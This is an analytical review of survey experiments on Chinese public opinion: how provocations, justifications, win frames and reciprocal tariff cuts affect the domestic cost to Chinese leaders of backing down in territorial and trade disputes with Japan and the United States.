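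Dafoe and colleagues add that provocative incidents can change the logic of deterrence. The leader in the earlier example would lose 10 by fighting and 7 by conceding, so he would concede. If the United States sends warships to convince him that he would lose more by fighting, his loss from fighting might rise to 11. But if his public sees the ships as an insult and his loss from conceding rises to 12, he would now rather fight. How often this happens depends on the size of the two effects, and a dip in approval of foreign policy is weak evidence of what leaders would lose in a war.

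### Why one grievance softens the public and another hardens it

Reminders of foreign wrongdoing thus raised approval in Weiss and Dafoe's study and lowered it in the other study. The most obvious difference between the reminders is when the wrongdoing happened. The injustices of the 1840s to the 1940s happened under other governments, and people don't expect the present one to respond to them militarily. The American flights were recent, and most took place while the current leadership was responsible for Chinese airspace.

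An explicit threat, like a recent provocation, gives the public a specific act to look for, so people can notice if the government doesn't perform it. Bluster and old grievances arouse similar feelings but give the public no such act to look for. The middle column of the table is an interpretation along these lines, and the right-hand column gives the findings.

| What respondents read or lived through | What it gave the public reason to expect | Effect on the government's standing |
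|---|---|---|
| An explicit threat of force, then inaction | The force threatened | Worse |
| Bluster, then inaction | Nothing in particular | Better |
| Present restraint will bring future success | Patience now, results later | Better |
| Foreign injustice, 1840s to 1940s | Nothing in particular | Better |
| Recent American flights near China | A response to the flights | Worse |
| American naval patrols during the survey | A response to the patrols | Worse |

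The interpretation fits all six findings, but it was proposed after the results were known, and other differences between the messages could explain them equally well. The old grievance involves several foreign powers, while the recent one involves only the United States. The reminder of humiliation may also make people feel united, while the reminder of the flights may make them feel that China is weak now. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, studying provocation in general, found suggestive evidence that it works through honour, vengeance and reputation, and a recent unanswered insult relates to all of these more directly than a nineteenth-century defeat does. Most of Li and Chen's respondents also gave reputation as their reason for disapproving of a broken promise.

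As summarised in the two studies, the designs do not settle the question, because each reminder has its own comparison and the two reminders differ in many ways. A cleaner test would describe the same unanswered incident to everybody and vary only its date, or only the government in power at the time. It could also give some respondents both messages. The Stanford experiment found that the humiliation narrative makes people more suspicious of foreign governments in disputes, so a government that relies on it in quiet years may make the next incident harder to ignore.

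### Preparing the public for a loss

A government that expects a setback can try to shape public expectations first. Before the South China Sea ruling, Beijing and its media repeatedly rejected the tribunal's jurisdiction, perhaps, Weiss suggests, to soften the blow of an adverse decision. Beijing had reason to worry, because most people expected China to do well in arbitration. In a survey about a hypothetical arbitration of China's territorial disputes, roughly 60 percent of respondents expected China to win totally or partly, 20 percent expected an even compromise, and 20 percent expected a partial or total loss. A majority supported international arbitration, possibly because they were so confident of winning. If the public believes that a tribunal has no authority, the government has nothing to concede when it loses. No experiment tested whether the campaign worked, though police stationed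 outside the Philippine embassy that week faced no protests.

Governments can also adjust publicity afterwards. Chubb pointed out that if American patrols became regular but quiet, Beijing could report fewer of them and so give the impression that the United States was standing down. Weiss reasoned similarly in advising Washington after the ruling, arguing that the more loudly Americans celebrated China's defeat, the more pressure or temptation Beijing would feel to respond with more than bluster.

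This makes it puzzling that Beijing sometimes gives embarrassing incidents heavy coverage at home. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* considers several motives, among them mobilising the regime's domestic allies and sending signals to foreign governments. The provocation results fit the signalling motive. If public anger makes doing nothing more damaging for leaders, then publicising an insult is one way to convince a foreign government that they will act, without making an explicit threat that anyone could later accuse them of not carrying out.

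## Which justifications make a retreat more acceptable?

In Quek and Johnston's 2015 survey experiment, *Can China Back Down?*, Chinese respondents judged a retreat more favorably when their leader replaced force with economic sanctions, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the harm a conflict would do to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. They judged it more harshly when the leader backed down in response to American military threats.

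### A crisis over the Diaoyu Islands

Li and Chen had asked about the invasion of an unnamed country. Quek and Johnston described a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. The underlying dispute was real and still sensitive. Japan's decision to nationalise the islands in 2012 had led tens of thousands of people to protest across China, according to The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism*, and the protests turned into vandalism and looting. If public opinion makes it hard for Chinese leaders to concede, the effect should appear in this dispute.

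The researchers compared the plain-concession baseline with approval of a leader who did one of the following:

- pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force
- invoked China's "peaceful identity"
- cited the costs of conflict to China's development
- accepted United Nations mediation
- backed down in the face of American military threats

The first four justifications raised approval above the baseline, and the last lowered it below that level. The article's abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it does not show which of the four helped most.

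The American threat also differs from the other four, which are things a leader could decide to say or do. No leader would choose to tell his public that he had given in to Washington, so the threat is better thought of as a circumstance in which he might have to retreat.

Experiments on justifications have mostly dealt with escalation in territorial disputes. According to *To War or Not to War*, a study of Japanese opinion on the Diaoyu Islands, none of the earlier experiments described the disputed territory as having changed hands. If a Chinese leader backs down over the Diaoyu Islands, Japan keeps islands it already controls. Justifying the loss of an island that China held would presumably be much harder.

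### Sanctions in place of force

A pledge of sanctions changes the government's policy as well as its explanation. The public gets an economic response instead of a military one, so the rise in approval may show only that people like sanctions. Other surveys suggest they do. In Chubb's 2013 survey of five cities, solid majorities backed economic sanctions in the maritime disputes, along with milder steps such as cancelling official visits. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) reported on a survey of 2,506 mainland adults that asked what China should do if it had to use force to stop Taiwan declaring independence. Most preferred economic sanctions or limited operations against Taiwan's offshore islands to a full-scale war.

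A better test of the justification would add a group told that the government had imposed sanctions without ever threatening force. If that group approved just as much, the sanctions themselves would explain the approval, and the retreat would hardly matter.

The pledge is also a new commitment. A leader who threatens Japan with force, backs down, and then never imposes the sanctions he promised has broken his word twice. In Li and Chen's peacekeeping survey, disapproval rose by about 7 points when the government promised troops and never sent them, and a promise of sanctions is not obviously safer to break. A vague promise of "countermeasures" might be safer if people treat it like bluster.

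### The cost to development

The economic argument has the most support from outside the experiment. In Chubb's survey, support for sending troops dropped by 13 points for the Diaoyu Islands and 14 for the South China Sea when respondents considered that it might harm China's economy. A separate question asked whether the government should be able to consider military force in an unspecified crisis. According to The Diplomat, 41 percent agreed for the Diaoyu Islands and 45 percent for the South China Sea.

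Subtracting those drops from the levels above would put support at about 28 and 31 percent, but this is only a rough guide because of the separate wording. Chubb concluded that if the Party decided it needed to calm a crisis, many citizens would be amenable to "national interest-based arguments" against a war that jeopardised economic ties. His questions were part of a longer survey that also covered wildlife and old-age pensions, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Chinese Public Opinion on the East China and South China Seas*. That probably helped, because respondents had less reason to treat the interview as a test of patriotism.

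Chubb did not compare randomly assigned groups, and respondents who heard a question about war followed by one about war and the economy could guess which answer the second was meant to encourage. More importantly, he asked about support for fighting, while Quek and Johnston's experiment measured approval of the leader who concedes. A person can oppose a war on economic grounds and still think poorly of a leader who threatened one and then withdrew. Since the two designs have different weaknesses but produced results in the same direction, the economic argument very likely has some effect.

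The economic argument for backing down does not persuade everybody. Men and people earning more than 10,000 yuan a month were disproportionately willing to send in the military even at the economy's expense, and they tended to oppose compromise on all the disputes. The Diplomat expected both groups to grow over the following two decades. Chubb expected more people to join the middle class and possibly come to think some of the islands were worth a war, but he added that it was a big step from there to assuming that the Party would act on that view.

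The economic argument also seems to work better as a reason not to fight than as a reason to share. Of the policies Chubb asked about, only sending in troops and Beijing's own formula, "shelve disputes and pursue joint development", failed to win a majority, while 57 percent of the same respondents supported seeking a compromise through negotiation. Under Beijing's formula, rival claimants would put sovereignty aside and exploit the resources together. This is also an economic argument for restraint, and it had been heavily criticized in China. Respondents were, on average, more than 90 percent confident in China's position in every dispute, so they may see joint development as giving away half of what belongs to them. Or the slogan may have acquired a bad reputation. Either way, a government using the economic argument would do better to stress the damage a war would cause than the profits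 of cooperation.

### Peaceful identity

It is a little surprising that the appeal to peaceful identity worked. *The Sources of National Pride* (2024), by Quek and two co-authors, found that American pride rested largely on ideas, while Chinese pride tended to have material sources, according to HKU's summary of Quek's research. That finding might have led one to expect Chinese respondents to care about growth but not about a claim about national character.

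The appeal to China's peaceful nature may work by making the withdrawal look consistent. A leader who threatens force and then withdraws contradicts himself, but if he persuades people that China is by nature slow to fight, they can see the threat as the exception and the withdrawal as normal. The appeal would then reduce the inconsistency cost. Comparing it with a plain concession can't confirm this, because that comparison doesn't separate the motives for disapproval. Some respondents may simply like peace and be pleased to hear their leader endorse it.

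A leader who justifies a retreat by appealing to China's peaceful nature comes close to promising restraint. If he then fights in the next crisis, he may incur a type II audience cost, which is public disapproval for fighting after promising to stay out.

### United Nations mediation

Accepting mediation lets a leader stop without appearing to yield to the other side, since he is responding to a third party. It probably matters that the mediator is the United Nations. In Chubb's survey, a majority of respondents saw the UN, not the battlefield, as the proper venue for settling the maritime disputes with Japan (The Japan Times 2014), and 61 percent approved of submitting the disputes to UN arbitration. China also has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, so a public that wants its country treated as a major power may find it easier to defer to the UN.

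Li and Chen found something similar. Across all versions of their peacekeeping scenario, 47.5 percent of respondents approved of the government's actions, compared with 33 percent in the invasion scenario. They take this as a sign that Chinese citizens prefer multilateral to unilateral intervention in other countries' conflicts. But the two scenarios differ in many other ways. For example, the government kept its word in one version of the peacekeeping scenario, but never did so after making threats in the invasion scenario.

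A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement that either can refuse, while an arbitrator gives a ruling that is supposed to bind them. Approval of mediation is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a ruling against China, and the South China Sea case suggests they would react badly if the government told them to. Asia Society's *Surveys Found Majority of Chinese Actually Supported South China Sea Arbitration* reports 62 percent support for arbitration in April 2013, which is so close to Chubb's figure that it may come from the same survey. By the time of the ruling in July 2016, senior officials had called the tribunal a "farce" and "nothing but a scrap of paper", and censors were having to curb online calls for war.

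The angry people online may never have belonged to the 62 percent, so their anger doesn't prove that the campaign changed anyone's mind. But Quek and Johnston ran their experiment in 2015, before the ruling. After a government has spent weeks teaching its public to despise one international tribunal, the public may be less impressed when the government accepts another international body's help in settling a dispute.

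### Why an American threat makes retreat harder

Approval was lower for a leader who backed down under American military threats than for one who simply conceded, especially among nationalists and hawks. Under a strategy of cost imposition, the United States tries to get Beijing to give up coercion by worsening its consequences for China. Quek and Johnston argue that, if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, this strategy may constrain them further.

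That argument depends on its "if". Like a provocation, an American threat raises what China would lose by fighting as well as what its leaders would lose by retreating, and a survey of the public can't show which increase is larger. The result shows that American threats have a drawback their advocates tend to leave out, but not that the threats fail.

US involvement might also change the public's attitude to war. Chubb found slightly less support for sending troops to the Diaoyu Islands than to the South China Sea, although Chinese grievances against Japan are far greater than those against any Southeast Asian country. He attributed this to "rational nationalism", since a war over the Diaoyu Islands would pit China against a strong Japanese military and possibly the United States. So the same people may be less willing to fight when America is involved, but harsher on a leader who gives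 way to it. This would put a leader in a very difficult position, but wouldn't necessarily push him towards war.

Status is the most natural explanation for why the same concession looks worse after an American threat. Retreating because a stronger country has ordered it means accepting a lower rank, whatever happens to the islands. In the recent survey reported by The Star, the mainland public wanted Beijing to be treated as an equal in its trade dispute with the United States, and was described as "ready to deal but not back down". This explanation also fits the finding that nationalists and hawks reacted most strongly. They presumably thought little of any concession to Japan and so had less approval left to withdraw, yet they withdrew more.

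But the threat may also lower approval by ruling out kinder explanations. Respondents who read only that the leader made concessions can assume he was thinking of the economy or wanted to keep the peace, and approval rose when the researchers mentioned reasons like these. Once respondents read about an American threat, fear becomes the obvious motive. If this is what happens, the effect is not specific to the United States, and a leader who faced a threat but also gave one of these reasons should recover part of the lost approval. Testing this would require showing respondents a threat and a justification together. That would also be the most realistic version of the experiment, because in a real crisis the Chinese public would hardly hear of an American threat without an official explanation.

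Respondents might also blame the leader's judgement. The United States has a defence treaty with Japan, so a leader who started a dispute with Japan should have expected American involvement. That would explain a general fall in approval more easily than a larger fall among nationalists and hawks.

Another Quek experiment, *Untying Hands* (2022), examines three ways a state can respond when its opponent has made a public threat and can no longer easily withdraw it: a counterthreat, reassurance, and normative framing, which means presenting the issue in terms of what is right. According to the summary on HKU's page, all three can reduce the public support leaders lose by backing down and the damage people think it does to their country's reputation. This complicates the earlier findings, since a counterthreat is a foreign military threat and here it makes retreat easier.

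It is unclear from the summary whether this result comes from Chinese respondents, so the two publics may simply differ. The source of the threat also differs. A counterthreat comes from the opponent in the dispute, and people may accept that a leader has good reason to reconsider after learning that his rival is serious. In the Diaoyu scenario, the opponent is Japan, but the threat comes from the United States, which has no claim to the islands. An experiment could easily test whether the source matters by having Japan make the threat in one version and the United States in another. Without that comparison, Quek and Johnston's finding is best read only as evidence about American threats in a dispute with Japan.

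This evidence also concerns threats that the public knows about, since the researchers told respondents about them. In practice, Chinese state media have a good deal of influence over whether the public connects a retreat with an American warning, and if Washington delivers the warning in private, they have no connection to hide. If the backlash comes from leaders being seen to obey, a private threat should carry the same risk of military harm but do the leaders much less political damage.

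### Standing at home and standing abroad

Most of Li and Chen's respondents who disapproved of a broken promise gave China's international reputation as their reason. A justification might therefore succeed by convincing people at home that foreigners will not think less of the country. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Quek, Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago, 2024) reports experiments in Japan that used the ongoing dispute with China. According to HKU's summary, the strategies that reduced a Japanese leader's loss of public support at home also reduced the damage to reputation that the Japanese public perceived, but they generally did not help the leader's reputation abroad.

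These results are from Japan, and justifications might affect a Chinese leader's reputation differently. If not, a well-chosen justification would make a retreat easier at home but leave rivals just as likely to doubt the leader's next threat. A leader who cared about both audiences would then have less freedom to back down than one would infer from the approval figures alone.

A justification that works for one kind of broken commitment may also fail for another. A 2023 study by Quek, Mark Souva and Weifang Xu examined democratic leaders who break an alliance treaty. The prospect of a costly war reduced the backlash, but various excuses that work when a leader abandons a threat did not. An ally relies on a promise in a way that an opponent does not rely on a threat. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison in China.

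### Persuading the public to cooperate

Beijing can also try to change how people feel about the foreign country, so that they resist a concession less. *Managing Nationalism* (Quek and Chan 2025) reports national survey experiments in China on the persuasion devices that the government uses to contain anti-foreign sentiment. Its "question-as-treatment" method used a survey question to persuade respondents, whereas most such experiments use a text. The devices made citizens more likely to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it.

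The gap between feeling and cooperation is useful to a government, since many people who will never like Japan can still accept a fisheries agreement with it. But the effect may be fragile, because the hostility remains and another incident could inflame it.

The devices worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, except when those citizens were clearly aware that the government was trying to persuade them. This is surprising, because propaganda would normally be expected to lose force when people notice it. *What is a Patriot?* (2024), another study by Quek, with two colleagues, that HKU summarised, found that most Chinese respondents understand patriotism as nationalism, and that this understanding is associated with more hawkish views on foreign policy. The highly patriotic citizens in Quek and Chan's experiments therefore probably resemble the nationalists who were harshest on a leader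 who yielded to American threats. If so, the people who most resent American pressure are more willing to accept a retreat when they can see that their own government is trying to persuade them.

Deference to the authorities may explain why some people accept a justification for retreat. Among the Chinese students whom Davies and colleagues surveyed, support for sending the navy to the Diaoyu Islands was higher among those who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, a disposition to submit to authority and stick to convention. People with that disposition might be just as willing to support restraint if the authorities called for it. Another explanation is that patriotic respondents who realise what the government wants give that answer without changing their opinion. The two are hard to tell apart in a survey, but the difference would matter in a crisis, because people who had merely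 given a safe answer could still be furious about a concession.

Chubb's survey offers some support for the idea that official messages can calm people. The Diplomat reports that respondents who learned about the disputes from state television and newspapers were more likely to favour compromise than those who relied on unofficial sources such as the microblogging site Weibo. This was a correlation, and people who prefer the evening news to Weibo no doubt differ in other ways. In *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation built on three empirical studies of Chinese foreign policy and public opinion, Yue (2021) likewise describes the state as influential in setting the political agenda, but also as able to mobilise nationalism.

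### Broader interests and strategic traps

Han and Fu took their justifications from language that Chinese diplomats already use, which should make them sound more familiar to respondents than invented ones. Their survey experiment has eight conditions, all set in territorial disputes, which vary the government's initial commitment, its later action, and its justification. When the government threatens and then backs down, some respondents read that it was "prioritizing broader interests" and others that it was "avoiding strategic traps". When it promises restraint and then escalates, the justifications are "foreign entanglement" and "betrayal of trust". Han and Fu expect both kinds of inconsistency to provoke disapproval, but their 2025 conference abstract gives no results.

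The "broader interests" justification resembles the development argument that Quek and Johnston tested, but it is vaguer. Respondents can take it to mean growth, stability, or a larger contest with the United States, whichever they find most convincing. Vagueness helped the government when it was making threats, but it is unclear whether it also helps when justifying a retreat, because people who want to know why their leader gave way may not consider "broader interests" an answer.

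A leader can justify a retreat by saying that Washington set a trap to draw China into a fight, perhaps to exhaust or isolate it. Withdrawing then spoils Washington's plan, whereas withdrawing under an American threat does what Washington wanted. If status explains the backlash that Quek and Johnston found, the trap should be among the most effective justifications, especially among nationalists. If people mainly dislike a retreat that looks fearful, it should help less, since avoiding a trap can look fearful too.

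Telling the public that a hostile power has laid a trap could backfire on the government, because it also describes a provocation. Reminders of recent American provocations reduced approval in experiments by Dafoe and colleagues.

### The responsible power

Chinese diplomats often describe their country as a responsible great power, and a government might well present a concession as what such a power does. None of the experiments described so far tested this justification. The closest one they tested was an appeal to peaceful identity, but a country can be peaceful by not acting abroad, whereas a responsible power has duties to others that it may fail to perform if it doesn't act.

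The little evidence about appeals to China's status comes from respondents who raised it themselves. When Li and Chen asked people why they disapproved of a government that had broken its promise to a United Nations mission, one wrote that China, "being a responsible great power", should take on its share of international humanitarian work. Another argued that a permanent member of the Security Council was obliged to send peacekeepers. Both cited China's rank to criticise the government for doing too little. They were among 33 respondents who thought taking part was the right thing to do, and these few comments don't show how common the idea is.

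Still, the comments show how explaining a retreat as a great power's responsibility could backfire on a government. Someone who accepts that great powers have responsibilities has a reason to ask why China is abandoning one. The claim suits a concession that looks like a contribution, such as joining a mission or accepting a rule that binds everyone, much better than giving way in a territorial dispute. The same respondents might object even to a contribution if the matter seemed remote. One person who opposed the peacekeeping mission listed the crises that China ought to deal with first, with the Diaoyu Islands ahead of corruption and unemployment.

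The peacekeeping experiment is also a rough test of whether responsible behaviour earns credit. Approval was hardly higher when China promised troops and sent them than when it stayed neutral. But the mission failed in every version, and nobody in the scenario described the decision as responsible. A government that described its decision that way after a successful mission might have earned more approval.

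## Can a concession be presented as a win or as part of an exchange?

Presenting a concession as a win or as part of an exchange can make it more acceptable to the Chinese public, but both approaches depend on what Washington does. Quek and Yeung (2026), in *Deescalating a Trade War*, report that 76 percent of Chinese respondents approved when China cut its tariffs and the United States matched the cut, compared with 63 percent when the United States did not. Koo and Quek (2024), in *Win-Win Deescalation*, found that some descriptions of a retreat made the Chinese public feel China had won, but that the same descriptions can harm Beijing when Washington uses them.

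### From islands to tariffs

Most experiments on retreat concern territory, where standing firm harms the public only if fighting breaks out. A trade war hurts people immediately, through more expensive imports and lost export orders. A government can also cut tariffs by a little or a lot, and its rival can cut its own in return.

To measure how Chinese citizens weighed the economic cost of the trade war against the embarrassment of losing it, Yue presented more than 3,000 of them with hypothetical outcomes in August 2018 and January 2019. The outcomes were based on the real bargaining with Washington, and in each the Chinese government either stood firm or backed down. The belief that standing firm improved China's reputation for resolve raised respondents' approval of it, while the expectation of economic losses lowered their approval. Yue then estimated how much each belief affected approval.

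Concern for reputation raised approval of standing firm over backing down, while concern about economic losses lowered it. Early in the trade war, economic losses had less than a fifth of the weight of reputation, but after the war had fully escalated, they had about half. Among doves, the respondents who viewed the United States more positively, the two concerns ended up almost cancelling out.

These estimates rest on a strong assumption. Yue randomised the outcomes people read about but not their beliefs about reputation or the economy, so something else, such as general trust in the government, could have shaped both those beliefs and their approval. But more than 500,000 Weibo posts suggest the same trend. As the trade war escalated, users wrote less about China's resolute stance and more about economic problems and the prospect of a settlement.

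A government that wants to back down from a trade war can therefore wait until its public tires of the economic costs. But waiting is slow and expensive, and it does not reduce the loss of reputation. Presenting the concession as a win is a more direct attempt to deal with that loss.

### Claiming victory while giving way

A win frame is a way for a government to present its concession to its own public as a win. Koo and Quek use the idea to propose "win-win de-escalation." One government wins because its rival backs down, and the rival also wins if it can convince its own public that backing down was a success. In a hypothetical case, a government that lifts half of its tariffs could announce that it had forced the other side to negotiate.

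Koo and Quek ran an experiment during the trade war and identified win frames that created a perception of winning and reduced what the Chinese government lost with the public by de-escalating. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it does not show whether a win frame helps a leader more than, say, an appeal to China's economic development.

With most justifications, such as protecting the economy, a leader admits that he gave way. A leader who claims a win denies that he lost, which should appeal more to people who care about China's reputation. But Washington can easily contradict him by announcing that the United States won, whereas it can do little to disprove a statement that China loves peace.

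The experiment exposed this weakness. When America used the same win frames, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort to de-escalate, even when America was the one backing down. This is odd, because Beijing should have an easy story to tell when its opponent retreats. There are at least two possible explanations:

- People may think that only one side can win, so that a confident American claim makes the Chinese claim look false.
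- They may treat the claim as information about the terms. If Washington is so pleased, perhaps it gave up very little.

If people see winning as zero-sum, any American boast should hurt Chinese leaders with the public, even one that gives no details of the deal. If people use boasts to learn about the deal, a boast should matter mainly when it includes what the United States kept or received. An experiment could test these explanations by showing some respondents an empty boast and others a boast about the terms.

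Americans also care about who gains more from a deal. In August 2018, Quek and Yeung asked 850 Americans about a proposal to remove limits on Chinese imports that would benefit both countries. Support fell by 0.71 on a seven-point scale when respondents read that China would gain significantly more than the United States, but by only 0.29 when the partner was an unnamed country. Boasting at home about winning a deal could therefore make it harder to defend in America, since foreign journalists report what Chinese state media publish.

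However, the same research found a limit to this competitiveness. According to the University of Hong Kong page on Quek's work, people wanted to gain more than their trade partner when both sides gained, but this preference was offset when the partner was losing out. The American public, at least, did not want a rival to be worse off for its own sake. This suggests that the safest way to claim victory is to say what a country gained, without comparing it with the other side. Both governments can say that their exporters will sell more without contradicting each other.

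### Paying back more, less or the same

Quek and Yeung tested concessions made as part of an exchange. Reciprocity means answering the other side's concession with one of your own. It is called balanced reciprocity when the two concessions are equal, semi-reciprocity when the response is smaller and super-reciprocity when it is larger. Earlier research had concentrated on equal exchanges, although unequal ones are common. In the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, for example, India agreed to cut its tariffs by about 6 percent in return for cuts of slightly more than 1 percent in the tariffs on its exports.

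In April and May 2023, the researchers surveyed 1,601 Chinese and 1,913 Americans, in samples matched to each national population on sex, age, ethnicity and geography. Respondents read a scenario set in 2025 in which the two countries were fighting a trade war that was costly to both. One country then called for cooperation and removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other responded by removing tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or by changing nothing.

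The design is "dyadic", meaning it covers both sides of one relationship. Chinese and American respondents read the same eight stories, so the researchers could measure how each story affected approval in both countries. Respondents said whether they approved of how their country had handled the situation. The researchers did not ask about the leader or the government because that question would have been more sensitive in China.

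| First move | Response | Chinese approval (%) | American approval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US removes tariffs on $100 billion | China removes tariffs on $150 billion | 79 | 77 |
| | China removes tariffs on $100 billion | 77 | 79 |
| | China removes tariffs on $50 billion | 84 | 63 |
| | China changes nothing | 70 | 60 |
| China removes tariffs on $100 billion | US removes tariffs on $150 billion | 76 | 67 |
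| | US removes tariffs on $100 billion | 76 | 72 |
| | US removes tariffs on $50 billion | 67 | 69 |
| | US changes nothing | 63 | 45 |

*Share of respondents in each country who approved of their own country's handling of the situation.*

About 200 Chinese respondents read each version, so a gap between two Chinese figures needs to be about 8 or 9 points to be distinguishable from chance.

### What an exchange does for Chinese approval

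When China moved first, its public's approval was 76 percent if the United States matched or exceeded the Chinese cut, 67 percent if it cut half as much, and 63 percent if it cut nothing. A matching or larger American cut thus raised approval of the Chinese concession by 13 points compared with no American cut. This figure resembles Quek and Johnston's measure for justifications, since both compare a concession that has a point in its favor with one that does not. It isn't an audience cost, because no one in the scenario had made a threat.

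Approval was only 4 points higher after half a concession than after none, a difference well within chance. Quek and Yeung suggest that people sort the reply into two categories, depending on whether the other side gave back at least as much as it received. This also fits the result at the top of the scale, where an extra $50 billion from the United States did not increase Chinese approval. These results give little support to the idea that a government could sell its public a partial American reply as a fair start.

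When the United States cut tariffs first, Chinese respondents were much less particular about how their own country replied. Between 77 and 84 percent approved whether China's cut was larger than, equal to or smaller than the American one, and 70 percent approved when China kept every tariff in place. Approval was significantly higher for the larger and smaller cuts than for no cut, but the 7-point gap between a matching cut and no cut could be due to chance.

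Surprisingly, China could give more than it received without losing approval. Respondents who wanted China to come out ahead should have disliked such a deal, and so should those who wanted equal treatment. They may have seen the larger tariff cut as good policy rather than a loss, because they had read that the tariffs were costly to both countries. If so, the result would be a poor guide to concessions that people regard as giving something away, such as access to a disputed island.

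Quek and Yeung suggest that people see $50 billion as a friendly gesture when their own country gives it, but feel taken advantage of when the other country gives the same amount in return for $100 billion. Other experiments by Quek and his co-authors have found the same bias in judgments of military moves, which people tend to see as defensive when their own country makes them and aggressive when the other side does.

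### Who should go first

The table shows why each government might prefer that the other move first. If Beijing moves first, it can expect at most about 76 percent approval from the Chinese public, and it risks 63 percent if Washington does not respond. If Washington moves first, any cut by Beijing gets at least 77 percent. Even when the United States had returned more than China gave, 16 Chinese respondents disapproved. Of the handful who explained why, two objected that China should not have gone first, and one of these wanted the Americans to start so that China could judge their sincerity.

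Beijing may also be tempted to return less than it received. Chinese approval was 7 points higher when China returned half of the American concession than when it returned all of it, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance. American approval was 16 points lower when China returned half, at 63 percent, almost as low as when China returned nothing. An American government that expected only half in return would gain little by making the first concession, and one that had already made it and received half would find it difficult to continue.

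Combined approval in the two countries was highest when the United States moved first and China returned at least as much, with between 77 and 79 percent approving in each. Something similar happened in Geneva in May 2025, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that both countries lower their tariffs for a 90-day truce and Beijing accepted, according to Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China?*. But Washington had begun that round of increases, so a Chinese citizen might see an American cut as ending a wrong rather than doing China a favour. Respondents in the experiment were told only that each side had imposed tariffs on the other, not which side was to blame.

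It also had no group in which the trade war goes on, because one country makes a concession in all eight stories. The table therefore shows what a reply adds to a first concession, but not whether the Chinese public would have preferred no concession. The 63 percent approval after an American refusal is encouraging for a government that wants to risk conceding first, but it is just possible that 80 percent would have approved of holding out.

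### How visible is a fair exchange?

The researchers used exact dollar amounts so that everyone would see how equal or unequal the exchange was. Real governments mostly negotiate over tariff rates, which differ from product to product, and each can choose the measure that makes its deal look best. A concession worth half as much in dollars might look equal if both governments cut their rates by the same percentage. The reciprocity and win frames overlap here, because a government that can't obtain an equal concession can still try to convince its public that it got one. When the concessions have no common unit, as in trading AI inspections for access to advanced chips, governments have even more room to make such claims and to dispute each other's.

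Neither government boasts in Quek and Yeung's stories. China "welcomes" the American cut and announces its own. If Koo and Quek are right about the effect of American win frames, an American president who declared victory after a balanced exchange could lower the Chinese approval rate of 77 percent. Nobody seems to have combined the two experiments, though adding a victory statement by one or both governments to the stories would be easy.

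### Nationalists and Party members

Most of the difference in approval between returning a concession and refusing to came from non-nationalists. Quek and Yeung counted respondents as nationalists if they gave a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale when asked how far China was superior to other countries. Nationalists generally supported their country whatever reply it gave, while approval among other respondents was especially low when it gave none. The Chinese results look similar for Communist Party members, who strongly supported every strategy.

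In *Can China Back Down?*, nationalists reacted most strongly against a leader who retreated under American military threats, so one might have expected them to resist tariff cuts too. Perhaps they objected more to yielding under threat than to conceding as such, and Quek and Yeung's respondents read about an invitation to work together. But people who think China is superior to other countries may also tend to approve of whatever it does, particularly when the question asks about the country. Such default approval would at least partly explain the flat results for nationalists and Party members.

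### When the demand comes with a penalty

Washington more often seeks economic concessions by threatening a penalty. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, studied such pressure over China's currency. American politicians had long complained that Beijing kept the yuan too cheap, which makes Chinese exports cheaper abroad and foreign goods more expensive in China. Letting the yuan rise would have been a concession to Washington, but it would also have made imports cheaper for Chinese consumers.

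A threat could push public opinion either way. It gives people a material reason to accept a policy change, since refusing now brings a penalty. But it may also remind them that they are Chinese and that a foreign power is demanding the change. Gueorguiev and colleagues examined both possibilities, among others, and concluded that economic coercion can reduce support for policy change in the country it targets.

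This agrees with Quek and Johnston's finding that pressure backfires, and it extends it. Their respondents thought worse of a leader who yielded to a military threat over islands. In the currency study, the threat was economic, and it made the policy itself less popular. A leader who wants to make a change for China's own reasons may thus find that an American ultimatum has made it harder to defend. (He could still say that he was ignoring the ultimatum, if people believed him.)

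Yue found that Chinese respondents became less attached to standing firm as American tariffs took effect. The apparent conflict may arise because the two findings describe different stages of the same dispute. People would react mainly to the insult when a threat is new and has not yet hurt them, then give more weight to the economic harm months later, after losing orders or jobs. Yue compared two dates, and other things changed between them, including the progress of the negotiations. Still, both findings are consistent with a public that dislikes coercion and gradually takes account of the harm it causes.

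American tariffs may also affect Chinese attitudes to other countries. Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021 to test what they call generalised reciprocity, the tendency to treat others as somebody else has treated you. They argue that protectionism by one country reduces the public's support for free trade in general. Reminders of American protectionist measures made Chinese respondents more supportive of raising trade barriers. If their argument is right, American tariffs could also make it harder for European or Japanese negotiators to win trade concessions from Beijing.

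Accusations can do similar damage. Tanja Schweinberger, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, ran survey experiments with 4,181 respondents in the United States and China. The claim that the other country breaks its trade promises reduced support for bilateral trade cooperation in both countries. A Chinese government that spends a year telling its public that Americans do not keep their word will therefore have more trouble defending an exchange with them, because the value of an exchange depends on the other side delivering its half.

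### What a rival can do to help

A rival's threats and boasts may make it harder for a leader to retreat, but Quek found in *Untying Hands* that a rival can also use a counterthreat, reassurance or normative framing to limit how much public support the leader loses by backing down.

The leader in the earlier example would lose 10 by fighting and 11 by conceding after an explicit threat, and 4 of that 11 comes from the public's punishment. If his rival can make his public more forgiving, reducing the punishment from 4 to 2, he would lose only 9 by conceding. He then backs down, and the rival gets what it wanted.

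Reassurance presumably works by easing fears about what will follow a concession, such as further demands. Normative framing presumably works by making the concession look like good conduct instead of weakness. Quek's respondents may not have been Chinese, so the study is stronger evidence that a rival can influence audience costs at all than that any of the three strategies would work on Chinese citizens.

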